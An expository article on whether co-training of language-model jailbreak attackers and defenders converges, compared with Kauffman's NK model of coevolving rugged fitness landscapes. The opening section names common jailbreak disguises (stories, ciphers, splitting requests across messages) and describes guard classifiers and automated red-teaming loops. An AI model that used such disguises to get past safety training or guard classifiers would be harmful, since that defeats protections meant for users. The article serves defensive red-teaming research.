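# Does joint training of jailbreak attackers and defenders converge? A comparison with Kauffman's NK model of coevolution

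## Attackers, defenders and the meanings of convergence

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Attackers usually disguise the harmful request by putting it in a story, encoding it in a cipher, or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. Developers respond with more training or with a guard classifier, a second model that screens prompts and replies. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) describes a jailbreaker meant to draw out disallowed responses while staying hard to detect, and a guardrail meant to block those responses without turning away too many ordinary users. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge, normally another model, decides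 that the defending model gave the harmful answer.

Adversarial training is older than chatbots. The recipe is to find inputs that defeat the current model, train the model to handle them correctly, and start again with the changed model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the mathematical form that much later work starts from. Their models classified images, and the attacks were changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. The objective is

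$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image and y is its correct label, with x and y drawn from a data distribution 𝒟. The attacker's change to the image is δ, the set of permitted changes is 𝒮, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change the attacker is permitted to make, and training seeks the parameters that minimize the average of that loss.

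In the image setting, the attacker is a short calculation. For each image, it starts from a random permitted change and follows the gradient of the loss upward for a few steps, carrying nothing over to the next image. Jailbreak research has increasingly replaced that calculation with a second language model that learns to write attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers train the attacker to produce adversarial prompts, train the defender on those prompts, and alternate "until some convergence criterion is met", a phrase that doesn't specify what has to converge.

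A trained attacker changes the loop because it has its own parameters and training history. When the defender fixes one vulnerability, the attacker has to learn to exploit another, starting from wherever its training has left it, and every update to one side changes what the other should learn next. Research groups arrange the updates differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) freezes one model while the other trains, then swaps them. Paulus and colleagues update both models concurrently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles.

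### The loop as a game

Liu and colleagues pose the contest as a min-max problem, which in simplified notation reads

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(p,q)\big],\qquad p\sim A,\quad q\sim D(\cdot\mid p)$$

The attacker's policy, A, is a probability distribution over prompts, and p is a prompt drawn from it. The defender's policy, D, gives a distribution over replies to p, and q is a reply drawn from that distribution. 𝔼 is again an average, here over prompts and replies. The reward r, which lies between −1 and 1, rates the safety of the exchange, and the defender tries to raise it while the attacker tries to lower it.

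This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Paulus and colleagues argue that jailbreaking is instead a general-sum game, in which gains and losses need not balance. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which fails as both a refusal and a useful answer but isn't a jailbreak. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The two sides are still opponents, but their payoffs no longer sum to zero.

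A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against what the opponent is doing now. A better response is any move that improves on the player's current payoff. Training mostly produces better responses, since each update shifts a model slightly in a direction that recently raised its payoff. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats idealised adversarial training as alternating best responses in a zero-sum game.

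A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from such an equilibrium. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, apply it to language models in this form:

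$$\mathrm{Expl}(\sigma)=\sum_{i}\Big(\max_{\sigma_i'}U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big)$$

The sum runs over the two players. U_i is player i's payoff, σ_i is their current strategy, σ_{-i} is the opponent's, and σ_i' is any alternative to σ_i. Each term is what player i could gain by switching to a best response while the opponent's strategy stays fixed, so the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's term matters most for safety. Researchers can estimate it by freezing the defender, optimising a new attacker against it, and measuring how much better the new attacker does than the old one.

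### Matching pennies

Two players, a defender and an attacker, each lay down a coin. The defender wins a point from the attacker if the coins match and loses a point to the attacker if they differ. In jailbreak terms, heads and tails are two disguises for a harmful request, and the defender can prepare for only one.

Suppose the players take turns, each making its best response to the other's current coin.

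| Step | Who moves | Defender | Attacker | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | heads | heads | +1 |
| 1 | attacker | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | defender | tails | tails | +1 |
| 3 | attacker | tails | heads | −1 |
| 4 | defender | heads | heads | +1 |

Step 4 repeats step 0, so play cycles forever. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player always has a reason to switch. The only equilibrium is mixed. Each player shows heads with probability one half, which makes heads and tails equally good for the other player. Over the four steps of the cycle, each player shows heads twice and tails twice, so the long-run frequencies match the equilibrium even though the players' choices at any single step do not.

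That agreement depends partly on the symmetry of the game. If a match on heads is worth three points instead of one and nothing else changes, both players show heads only a third of the time at equilibrium. Alternating best responses still go through the same four steps, so each player's average settles at half heads and half tails instead of the equilibrium mixture.

The fix is to let each player respond to the opponent's whole record, not just the latest move. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach equilibrium. Convergence can be slow, however. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with 20 actions per player in which the exploitability of these averages shrinks like t^(−1/4) after t rounds, so halving it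 takes sixteen times as many rounds. Larger games in the same family converge even more slowly. Robinson's guarantee does not hold outside zero-sum games. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe a three-action, general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley, in which fictitious play never converges to a Nash equilibrium.

More gradual learning does not stop the circling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who favour whatever has worked best so far, with a penalty that keeps them from switching to it entirely. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, such as matching pennies, the players' average play approaches equilibrium, but their actual play keeps returning close to where it began.

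Jailbreaking differs from matching pennies in that the defender reads the prompt before it answers, whereas in pennies both players choose before either coin is shown. *MAGIC* (2026), another co-training paper, therefore models the contest as sequential, with the defender moving second. A defender that could set its reply to every possible prompt separately would not need to keep adapting to the attacker, because, as Paulus and colleagues observe, its best reply to a given prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. Real defenders cannot do this, because one set of parameters, fixed by training before the prompt arrives, governs the replies to all prompts. Where learning to resist one disguise weakens resistance to another, choosing those parameters is much like choosing a side of the coin without seeing the opponent's.

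### Four things called convergence

People who report that co-training converged may mean any of four things, and matching pennies with alternating best responses pulls them apart.

| What converges | How to check | In matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stop changing | Compare successive versions of each model | No: one player switches at every step |
| Scores against the current opponent level off | Plot reward or attack success by round | Yes, if one records the score after each defender turn: always +1 |
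| Averages over time settle | Tally how often each action occurs over the run | Yes: half heads, half tails |
| Exploitability becomes small | Optimise a new opponent against each frozen player | No: it equals 2 at every step |

Score plateaus, which training curves show, are the easiest form of convergence to observe. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, say in the caption to a plot of attacker and defender rewards that they optimise both "until convergence".

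A slightly larger example shows that attack success can plateau even when the defender is still changing and still vulnerable. An attacker can use ten disguises. The defender has room for one filter, which cuts the success rate of the disguise it targets from 90% to 10% and does nothing against the other nine. Each round, the attacker switches to the next disguise, and the defender then retrains its filter to match. Attack success measured at the end of each round is always 10%. Yet the defender's parameters change every round, and a new attacker that uses any of the other nine disguises against the frozen defender will succeed 90% of the time.

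The averages in this example settle at one tenth for each filter. A developer could deploy the average by keeping all ten versions of the defender and picking one at random for each conversation. No attacker could then do better with one disguise than with another, so exploitability would be zero. Yet attack success would be 82%, because the right filter would be in place only one time in ten. Low exploitability means that neither side can improve its result with the moves it has, and that result may still be very bad for the defender. Liu and colleagues prove that every reply is safe at a Nash equilibrium of their game, but the proof assumes that the defender can always give a plain refusal for a reward of zero, which the one-filter defender cannot do.

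Exploitability is also the hardest of the four to measure. In large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an opponent against the frozen player. This method errs in one direction, since a badly trained opponent makes the frozen player look less exploitable than it is. It can still expose weaknesses that ordinary matches miss. In Leduc poker, a toy version of the card game, one of the paper's learned agents lost 0.72 points a game to a strong opponent. Opponents trained against it took 4.46 points, summed over the two seats. The agent's exact exploitability was 4.78, slightly worse than that of a player that acts at random.

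### Cycles and arms races

A run that keeps changing may be a cycle or an arms race. In a cycle, the players return to earlier strategies, and the defender has lost what it learned about an early attack by the time that attack returns. In an arms race, both sides keep improving against a fixed standard. If the defender in the example above has room for ten filters and keeps every one it trains, while the attacker invents a new disguise each round, the end-of-round log still shows 10% throughout. But the round-ten defender now stops all ten earlier attacks, while the one-filter defender stops only the latest.

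Biologists met the same difficulty with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that infection rates between contemporaries may barely change while both populations adapt, because each side's adaptations offset the other's. Researchers therefore use time-shift experiments, in which they thaw a frozen population from one date and test it against opponents from the past, present and future. If both sides do steadily better against older and older opponents, the results suggest an arms race. Under fluctuating selection, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against those from further back. Both patterns occur. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, laboratory cultures more often show arms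 races, while phages on horse chestnut leaves infected recent bacteria well and bacteria from four months earlier less well. Authors use the term "Red Queen" differently. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reserves it for fluctuating selection, while *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which language models evolve programs that fight one another, uses it in connection with an open-ended arms race.

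Saved checkpoints make time-shift tests easy to run on language models, and Ma and colleagues ran one. Their final attackers raised the attack success rate against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%, and their trained defenders cut the untrained attacker's rate from 40% to nearly zero, so both sides had improved by a fixed standard. But payoffs varied widely in the middle of the run, which they interpret as a period when beating one opponent did not imply beating the next. A single run may therefore go through something like a cycle and still end with real gains.

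To ask whether joint training of jailbreak attackers and defenders converges is thus to ask which of the four quantities stops changing and, if the parameters never do, whether their continuing movement is a cycle or an arms race. Convergence is not guaranteed. Balcan and colleagues have proved that alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, and Raj and Deb list as an open question whether alternating co-evolution still converges once many attackers and defenders adapt side by side. It is not yet known which features of the two learners determine the outcome. Two candidates are the number of local optima where each side can get stuck when it improves only by small steps, and how much a step by one side disrupts what the other has already learned.

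## Ruggedness: the NK model of one adapting agent

In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model, in which a single number controls how many local optima an adapting agent can get stuck on. He built on the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 image of a landscape where each point is a possible genotype and the height of the ground is its fitness. A population evolves by moving uphill until it reaches a peak, and if there are many peaks, the one it reaches depends on where it started. The NK model is not specific to genes, but that does not establish that prompts or model weights form such a landscape.

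### The definition

The agent has N traits, each either present (1) or absent (0), which makes 2^N possible configurations. Two configurations are neighbours if they differ in exactly one trait. Every trait contributes something to fitness, and how much depends on its own state and on the states of K other traits, where K can be anything from 0 to N − 1. The fitness of the whole configuration is the mean of the contributions:

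$$W(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\big(s_i;\,s_{i_1},\dots,s_{i_K}\big)$$

Here s is the configuration, s_i is the state of trait i, w_i is that trait's contribution to fitness, and s_{i_1} to s_{i_K} are the states of the K partner traits that affect this contribution. A trait and its K partners have 2^(K+1) joint states, so each trait has a table of that many entries. Each entry is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. A trait's partners may be its nearest neighbors in a row or a random selection. Newman and Palmer point out in *Models of Extinction* that both the numbers and the choice of partners stay fixed, so a configuration has the same fitness every time the agent visits it.

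Biologists call this dependence epistasis, in which the effect of changing one gene depends on the state of others. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, justify the random tables by arguing that interactions among genes are too complex to specify, so random numbers capture their effects best. Physicists had already taken that approach to disordered magnets called spin glasses. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, give the standard illustration. Four spins, each pointing up or down, sit at the corners of a square. Three of the neighbouring pairs have lower energy when their spins point the same way, and the fourth has lower energy when its spins point in opposite ways. No arrangement gives all four pairs their lower energy, and physicists call such a loop frustrated. The NK model has the same kind of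 conflict, because a change that raises one trait's contribution may lower the contributions of other traits that depend on it.

Random tables also make the interactions as disruptive as possible. When any one of a trait's K + 1 inputs changes, the trait's contribution is replaced by an unrelated number. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, compares this to pulling a card out of a house of cards. Real interactions may be much milder. The model provides statistics on how many peaks a landscape with a given N and K has on average, how high they are, and how far an agent climbs to reach one.

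### Three traits

Kauffman and Johnsen illustrate the model with a three-trait landscape that had appeared in Kauffman and Weinberger's *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (1989). Each trait depends on both of the others, so N = 3 and K = 2.

| Configuration | Contributions of traits 1, 2 and 3 | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 | 001, 100 |
| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 011 |
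| 010 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 | none |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 | 001, 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

An adaptive walk moves repeatedly from a configuration to a fitter neighbour and stops when no neighbour is fitter. From 000, the agent can step directly to 100, which has fitness 0.83, and the walk ends there. It can instead step to 001, which is slightly fitter than 000, but then the only upward path leads through 011 to 111, which has fitness 0.70. The walk stops at 111 because all three of its neighbours are less fit. Getting from 111 to 100 takes two changes, and whichever comes first lowers fitness, to 0.63 or 0.40.

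The two peaks arise because adding trait 2 or trait 3 alone to 100 is harmful, but once either is present, adding the other helps. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues call this reciprocal sign epistasis in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017). If interactions change only the size of a trait's effect, and not whether it helps or harms, the landscape has a single peak.

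How the agent chooses its steps also affects which peak it reaches. If all eight starting points are equally likely and the agent picks among fitter neighbours at random, it reaches the higher peak one time in three. If it always takes the fittest neighbour, it reaches it from five of the eight.

### One peak at K = 0

When K is zero, each trait has a better state and a worse one, regardless of the other traits. The only peak is the configuration with every trait in its better state, and the agent can reach it from anywhere by switching one trait at a time. A random start has about half the traits in their worse state, so the walk takes N/2 steps on average. No step changes fitness by more than 1/N, so the slope is gentle when N is large. The peak's expected fitness is 2/3 because each trait contributes the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3.

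### Many peaks at K = N − 1

At the other extreme, each trait's contribution depends on every trait. Changing any one of them redraws all N contributions, and a neighbour's fitness is then unrelated to the agent's own. This makes the peaks easy to count. A configuration is a local peak if it is fitter than its N neighbours. Those N + 1 fitnesses are independent draws from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of being the highest, namely 1/(N + 1). With 2^N configurations in all, the expected number of peaks is

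$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

For three traits that gives two peaks, as in the example, and for sixteen it gives about 3,855. The count also depends on how many traits the agent can change in one move. Kauffman and Levin showed that if it can change one or two at once, a peak must be the fittest of 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 configurations, itself included, instead of N + 1. For sixteen traits, this lowers the expected number of peaks to about 478.

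Walks on this landscape are short. If all configurations are ranked by fitness, a fitter neighbour picked at random is equally likely to fall anywhere above the agent, so on average each step halves the fraction of configurations that are still fitter. De Martino and Giansanti give a short proof in *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model*. Once that fraction falls below about 1/N, the agent's N neighbours will probably not include a fitter one, and the walk ends. A typical walk lasts about ln N steps, somewhat fewer than the log₂ N that halving would give, because each step multiplies the remaining fraction by a random number between 0 and 1 whose natural logarithm averages −1. This typically cuts the fraction by a factor of about 2.7 per step. With 10,000 traits, a walk lasts about nine steps, compared with 5,000 when K = 0.

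The figure of ln N assumes that the agent moves to a fitter neighbour chosen at random. Nowak and Krug (2015) compare other rules in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*. A greedy agent, which always moves to the fittest neighbour, stops after about 1.7 steps on average, however large N is. A reluctant agent, which takes the smallest available improvement, takes about N/2 steps in their simulations but ends on lower peaks than the greedy agent, so a longer walk does not necessarily lead to a higher peak.

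The peaks also get lower as N grows. Fitness is a mean of N random numbers, and such means bunch ever more tightly around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12N). A typical peak is the best of about N + 1 of these means, which puts it roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the middle:

$$\text{typical peak height}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{6N}}$$

For 96 traits, the formula gives 0.59, and Kauffman and Weinberger's simulated walks ended at 0.58 on average. For 10,000 traits, it gives 0.51, barely better than a random configuration. Kauffman called this decline the complexity catastrophe.

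Part of the catastrophe comes from defining fitness as the mean of the contributions. Newman and Palmer observe that if fitness were their sum, peaks would rise with N. But rescaling does not remove the gap between an ordinary peak and the best one. The best of 2^N configurations lies some multiple of √N standard deviations above the middle, far beyond the √(2 ln N) of an ordinary peak, and Kauffman and Weinberger report that the highest peak does not seem to sink as N grows. Good configurations therefore exist, but short uphill walks do not reach them. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, prove that when K grows in proportion to N, the landscape has exponentially many near-best configurations with almost nothing in common, and that close to the maximum no path of near-best configurations connects them.

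### Between the extremes

For intermediate K, Kauffman and Weinberger ran 100 walks from random starts at each setting. These are their averages for 96 traits with randomly chosen partners.

| K | Height of the peak reached | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 34.7 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 16.0 |
| 48 | 0.62 | 9.3 |
| 95 | 0.58 | 5.1 |

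Walks get steadily shorter as K increases, but the peaks rise before they fall. A little interaction raises them, probably because each trait then has more than two possible contributions while conflicts are still rare enough to resolve. The peaks don't fall back to their height without interaction until K = 24. Kauffman and Johnsen's general statement that peaks get lower as K increases therefore holds only from moderate K upward.

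The number of peaks grows much faster with K. In landscapes with 16 traits, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. At K = 15 they found 4,370, more than the formula's 3,855, and could not explain the difference. At K = 2 the highest peaks lie close together and attract walks from the largest areas, so an agent that finds one good peak is probably near others. This pattern fades as K rises.

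The number of peaks depends on which traits interact as well as on K. Hwang and colleagues show that the choice of interacting traits can make an enormous difference, although Kauffman and Weinberger thought it made little. In their star-shaped arrangement, K central traits influence every fitness contribution, and the remaining traits do not interact with one another. Once the central traits are set, each of the others has one better state, so each setting of the central traits allows at most one peak. There are 2^K such settings, so at K = 2 the landscape has at most four peaks, even with a million traits. In more usual arrangements, the number of peaks grows exponentially with N.

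Altenberg describes a more general model that drops the rule that every trait has its own fitness contribution. It has a set of traits, a separate set of fitness components, and a matrix recording which traits affect which components, so a trait may affect many components or only one. One of Altenberg's experiments suggests that selection can shape ruggedness. The agent grew by adding traits with random connections, and kept a new trait only if it raised fitness. As fitness increased, the traits it kept tended to affect few components, and the resulting peaks were several standard deviations higher than on ordinary NK landscapes with the same connections.

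Counting peaks is also a rough way to measure how hard a landscape is to climb. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) compares the count with a measure based on 5,000 simulated walks per landscape, and finds only a weak correlation for most types of landscape. Many tiny peaks that few walks reach may hinder the climb less than a single broad peak of mediocre height.

### What the model leaves out

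Even for one agent, the model simplifies by treating a whole population as a single point that moves as a unit. Kauffman and Johnsen defend this for the case where useful mutations are rare and spread quickly, so that nearly all members are identical. A very large population behaves differently because some of its members are already several changes away from the majority, perhaps on the slope of a higher peak. According to *Adaptive walks and extreme value theory* (2011), the most common genotype in such a population can jump from one peak to a higher one, and on a fully random landscape it stops only at the highest peak. At high mutation rates, however, a population may fail to stay even on the peak it has found.

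The restriction to single changes matters just as much. In the three-trait example, an agent that could change two traits at once would go directly from 111 to 100. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes extended walks that allow such jumps by weighing the gain in fitness against the number of mutations needed.

The model has no neutral moves either, because two random decimals almost never tie. If 110 had a fitness of 0.70 instead of 0.63, an agent at 111 could move there without losing fitness and then climb to 100. Such ties are common in biology, where most mutations at the molecular level have no visible effect. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) describes two variants of the model that produce ties, one of which limits each contribution to a few possible values. In the simulations of *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular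 species*, the climber reached higher fitness on more neutral landscapes. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) reports that the usual measures of ruggedness miss this effect, so two landscapes that look equally rugged may differ in how easily an agent gets stuck.

Finally, the tables never change. Fitness rises at every step and the number of configurations is finite, so every walk ends, however rugged the landscape. This is no longer guaranteed once the first agent's tables also depend on a second agent's traits.

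## Coupling: two agents that reshape each other's landscape

Kauffman and Johnsen joined two NK landscapes by letting each trait's contribution to fitness depend on some of the other agent's traits. They picture the agents as a frog and a fly. Once the frog has a sticky tongue, the fly is less fit even though it has not changed, and slippery feet, which may have been useless before, would now help it.

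In the coupled model, a trait's contribution depends on its own state, on K other traits of the same agent, and on C traits of the opponent. If the agent's configuration is a and the opponent's is b, the agent's fitness is

$$W(a;b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\big(a_i;\,a_{i_1},\dots,a_{i_K};\,b_{j_1},\dots,b_{j_C}\big)$$

The b terms are the states of the C opponent traits that affect trait i. The rest of the model is the same as for a single agent. Each trait now needs a table with 2^(K+1+C) random entries, so at K = 8 and C = 8 a table has 131,072 entries instead of 512. The opponent has its own tables, filled with separate random numbers, and a move that helps one agent may help or harm the other.

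While the opponent's traits stay fixed, the agent faces an ordinary NK landscape. When the opponent changes one trait, on average C of the agent's N contributions switch to different random numbers. K controls how rugged the landscape is at any moment, and C controls how much of it changes when the opponent changes a trait.

### A peak becomes a slope

*On Sexual Selection* (Bull, 2021) gives an example table for one trait with K = 1 and C = 1. It has eight entries, one for each combination of the trait, its partner trait and one trait of the opponent. If the rest of the agent's fitness stays constant, these entries alone determine which changes are improvements.

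| Agent's two traits | Score if the opponent's trait is 0 | Score if the opponent's trait is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 01 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

While the opponent's trait is 0, the agent has two peaks, 00 and 11. At 11 it has the best score in the table, 0.98. If the opponent then switches to 1, the agent's score drops to 0.03, the worst in the table, and changing either of its own traits would raise it. The only peak is now 10.

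### Three update rules

Kauffman and Johnsen's agents take turns, and a generation is one turn for each. They tried three rules for what an agent does on its turn:

- **Random:** the agent tries changing one trait, chosen at random, and keeps the change if it raises the agent's fitness.
- **Fitter:** the agent looks at all N single changes and picks at random among those that raise its fitness.
- **Greedy:** the agent makes the single change that raises its fitness most.

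Under all three rules, the agent judges a change against the opponent's current configuration and ignores how the opponent might react. In game-theoretic terms, the random and fitter rules produce better responses, and the greedy rule produces the best response available with one change. Newman and Palmer point out that the random and fitter rules differ only in how long adaptation takes, since many random tries fail. The greedy rule differs in kind because it is deterministic.

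The agents stop when neither can improve by changing a single trait. Kauffman and Johnsen call this a "Nash" equilibrium, in quotation marks. In a true Nash equilibrium, neither agent could do better by switching to any of the roughly 16.8 million configurations possible with 24 traits. The simulated agents compare their configuration only with the 24 that differ from it by one trait, so the points where they stop are local equilibria.

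The table above can show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the opponent has one trait and scores higher when that trait matches the agent's second trait. Under the greedy rule, play can then go as follows.

| Who moves | Agent | Opponent | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 11 | 0 | 0.98 |
| opponent | 11 | 1 | 0.03 |
| agent | 10 | 1 | 0.65 |
| opponent | 10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| agent | 11 | 0 | 0.98 |

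The last row repeats the first, so the pair will cycle forever. The pair does have an equilibrium, with the agent at 00 and the opponent at 0, but the greedy agent never reaches it because a larger improvement always leads elsewhere. Under the fitter rule, the agent moves twice per loop, and each time one of its two possible improvements leads to the equilibrium. The chance of completing a loop is therefore one in four, and the pair soon settles. The equilibrium is only local, since an agent that could change both traits at once would move from 00 to 11.

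### What the 1991 simulations found

With 24 traits per agent, a pair has about 280 trillion joint states, and the model's definition doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach one where both stop changing. Kauffman and Johnsen's first result was that pairs often do. For each setting, they ran 100 pairs and recorded how many were still changing as the generations passed. At both C = 1 and C = 8, pairs with higher K settled sooner. Pairs with K above C settled quickly, while those with K below C still reached equilibria but took very long on average. Kauffman and Johnsen call K = C "a crude dividing line". They also report, without showing the data, that settling takes longer as N grows.

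A larger experiment gave the two agents different degrees of ruggedness. K was 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each agent, and C was 1, 8 or 20. For each combination, 300 pairs ran for 250 generations under the random rule. Kauffman and Johnsen recorded fitness at the equilibrium for pairs that settled, and averaged it over the last 85 generations for the rest.

At every K, as C rose, fewer pairs settled and agents that were still moving had lower fitness. The effect of K on fitness depended on C and on whether the pair had settled.

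| | C = 1 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness while still moving | Higher for low-K agents | Higher for high-K agents |
| Fitness at a local equilibrium | Higher for low-K agents | Higher for low-K agents |
| Average over all pairs | Highest when K is low | Highest when K is high |

At C = 20, an agent that increased its own K also helped its opponent. While a pair was still moving, an agent with K = 2 did better against an opponent with K = 4 than against one with K = 2, and better still against one with K = 16. This is probably because an agent on a rugged landscape soon gets stuck and then stops disturbing its opponent.

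Only some kinds of internal complexity help in this way. *Coevolving Boolean and Multi-Valued Regulatory Networks* (2023) studies a variant in which a network of interacting genes produces each agent's traits. When C was above 3, sparse connections inside both networks appeared to benefit both agents.

The 1991 experiments show clear trends but do not locate a sharp boundary. C took only three values in the larger experiment, and 250 generations is a short run. Under the random rule, each agent tries each of its 24 traits only about ten times. An agent with one improvement left needs 24 tries on average to find it, and the opponent may move in the meantime.

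### Why K speeds settling and C slows it

Coupling does not make local equilibria any rarer on average. Let M be the expected number of peaks on a single landscape with a given N and K. A given configuration is then a peak with probability M/2^N, whatever the opponent's configuration is, because the opponent only determines which of the random numbers apply. The two agents' tables are independent, so a given joint state is a local equilibrium with probability (M/2^N)². There are 2^(2N) joint states, which makes the expected number of local equilibria

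$$2^{2N}\left(\frac{M}{2^N}\right)^2=M^2$$

The result depends on K, through M, but not on C. Squaring Kauffman and Weinberger's peak counts for 16 traits gives about 680 local equilibria at K = 2 and 1.2 million at K = 8. That is one joint state in 6.4 million at K = 2 and one in 3,500 at K = 8, so a pair of agents is much more likely to come across an equilibrium on rugged landscapes. The calculation assumes that the tables are independent, which they are not in a zero-sum game.

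C matters because it determines how much an agent loses when its opponent moves. Suppose the agent has worked its way up to fitness W. A move by the opponent replaces about C of its contributions, which average W, with random numbers that average 0.5, provided the new combinations have not come up before. The expected change in fitness is

$$-\frac{C}{N}\,(W-0.5)$$

For an agent with 24 traits and a fitness of 0.7, one move by the opponent lowers fitness by an average of 0.008 at C = 1, 0.07 at C = 8 and 0.17 at C = 20. The loss at C = 20 erases most of what the agent had gained over a random configuration. The agent must then climb again, and each step disturbs the opponent in the same way. A higher K shortens the climb and so reduces the number of disturbances.

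The same reasoning explains why fitness at equilibrium hardly depended on C in the simulations. An agent at equilibrium is on a peak of an ordinary NK landscape, and the typical height of such peaks depends on N and K.

### Slow settling and true cycles

A pair that is still moving when a simulation ends may settle later, or it may never settle. Under the greedy rule, these cases are easy to tell apart because the current joint state and whose turn it is determine the next joint state. There are finitely many joint states, so every greedy pair eventually either stops or enters a repeating cycle. Kauffman and Johnsen found that repeating cycles arose "rather frequently" when K was less than C, though they give no count.

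Under the random and fitter rules, returning to an earlier joint state does not prove that the pair will cycle forever, because the agents may choose differently the next time. The pair will eventually settle if some series of improvements leads to a local equilibrium from every joint state it can reach, though this may take a long time. If no such series exists, the pair will keep moving forever.

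Matching pennies, which fits the coupled model with N = 1, K = 0 and C = 1, never settles under any of the three rules. When the tables are random, one in eight pairs of this size has no local equilibrium.

Kauffman and Johnsen write that pairs with K below C still find equilibria after a long wait, but Newman and Palmer write in their review that systems in this regime never reach one. For larger agents, the published runs cannot show which description is right, because simulations of a few hundred or a few thousand generations are consistent with both.

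A long period without changes does not prove that the agents have settled, either. In one 1991 run, eight agents with C = 1 and K well above 8 went longer and longer without changing. Then one agent would find an improvement and set off a burst of changes among the others. The last change came after about 1,600 generations.

### More than two agents

Each trait depends on C traits in every other agent, so adding agents increases the number of outside influences on it. Kauffman and Johnsen suggest K = S × C as a rough boundary, where S is the number of agents, but stress that the exact relationship is unknown. They tested agents with N = 24, K = 10 and C = 2. Four agents (S × C = 8) reached a local equilibrium within 2,000 generations, while eight agents (S × C = 16) and sixteen agents (S × C = 32) had not reached one after 8,000. With sixteen agents, fitness hovered just above 0.5, the value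 for a random configuration, and sometimes fell below 0.4, so continual adaptation had brought almost no benefit.

If each agent interacts with only some of the others, the number of its neighbours takes the place of S. Newman and Palmer argue that the boundary should then be proportional to C times the number of neighbours. An agent changes L traits on its way to a peak, so the chance that it disturbs a given neighbour grows with both C and L. Any of an agent's neighbours may disturb it, so it will probably be disturbed again once the product of C, L and the number of neighbours is large enough. If L is proportional to 1/K, the value of K needed to prevent this grows in proportion to C times the number of neighbours.

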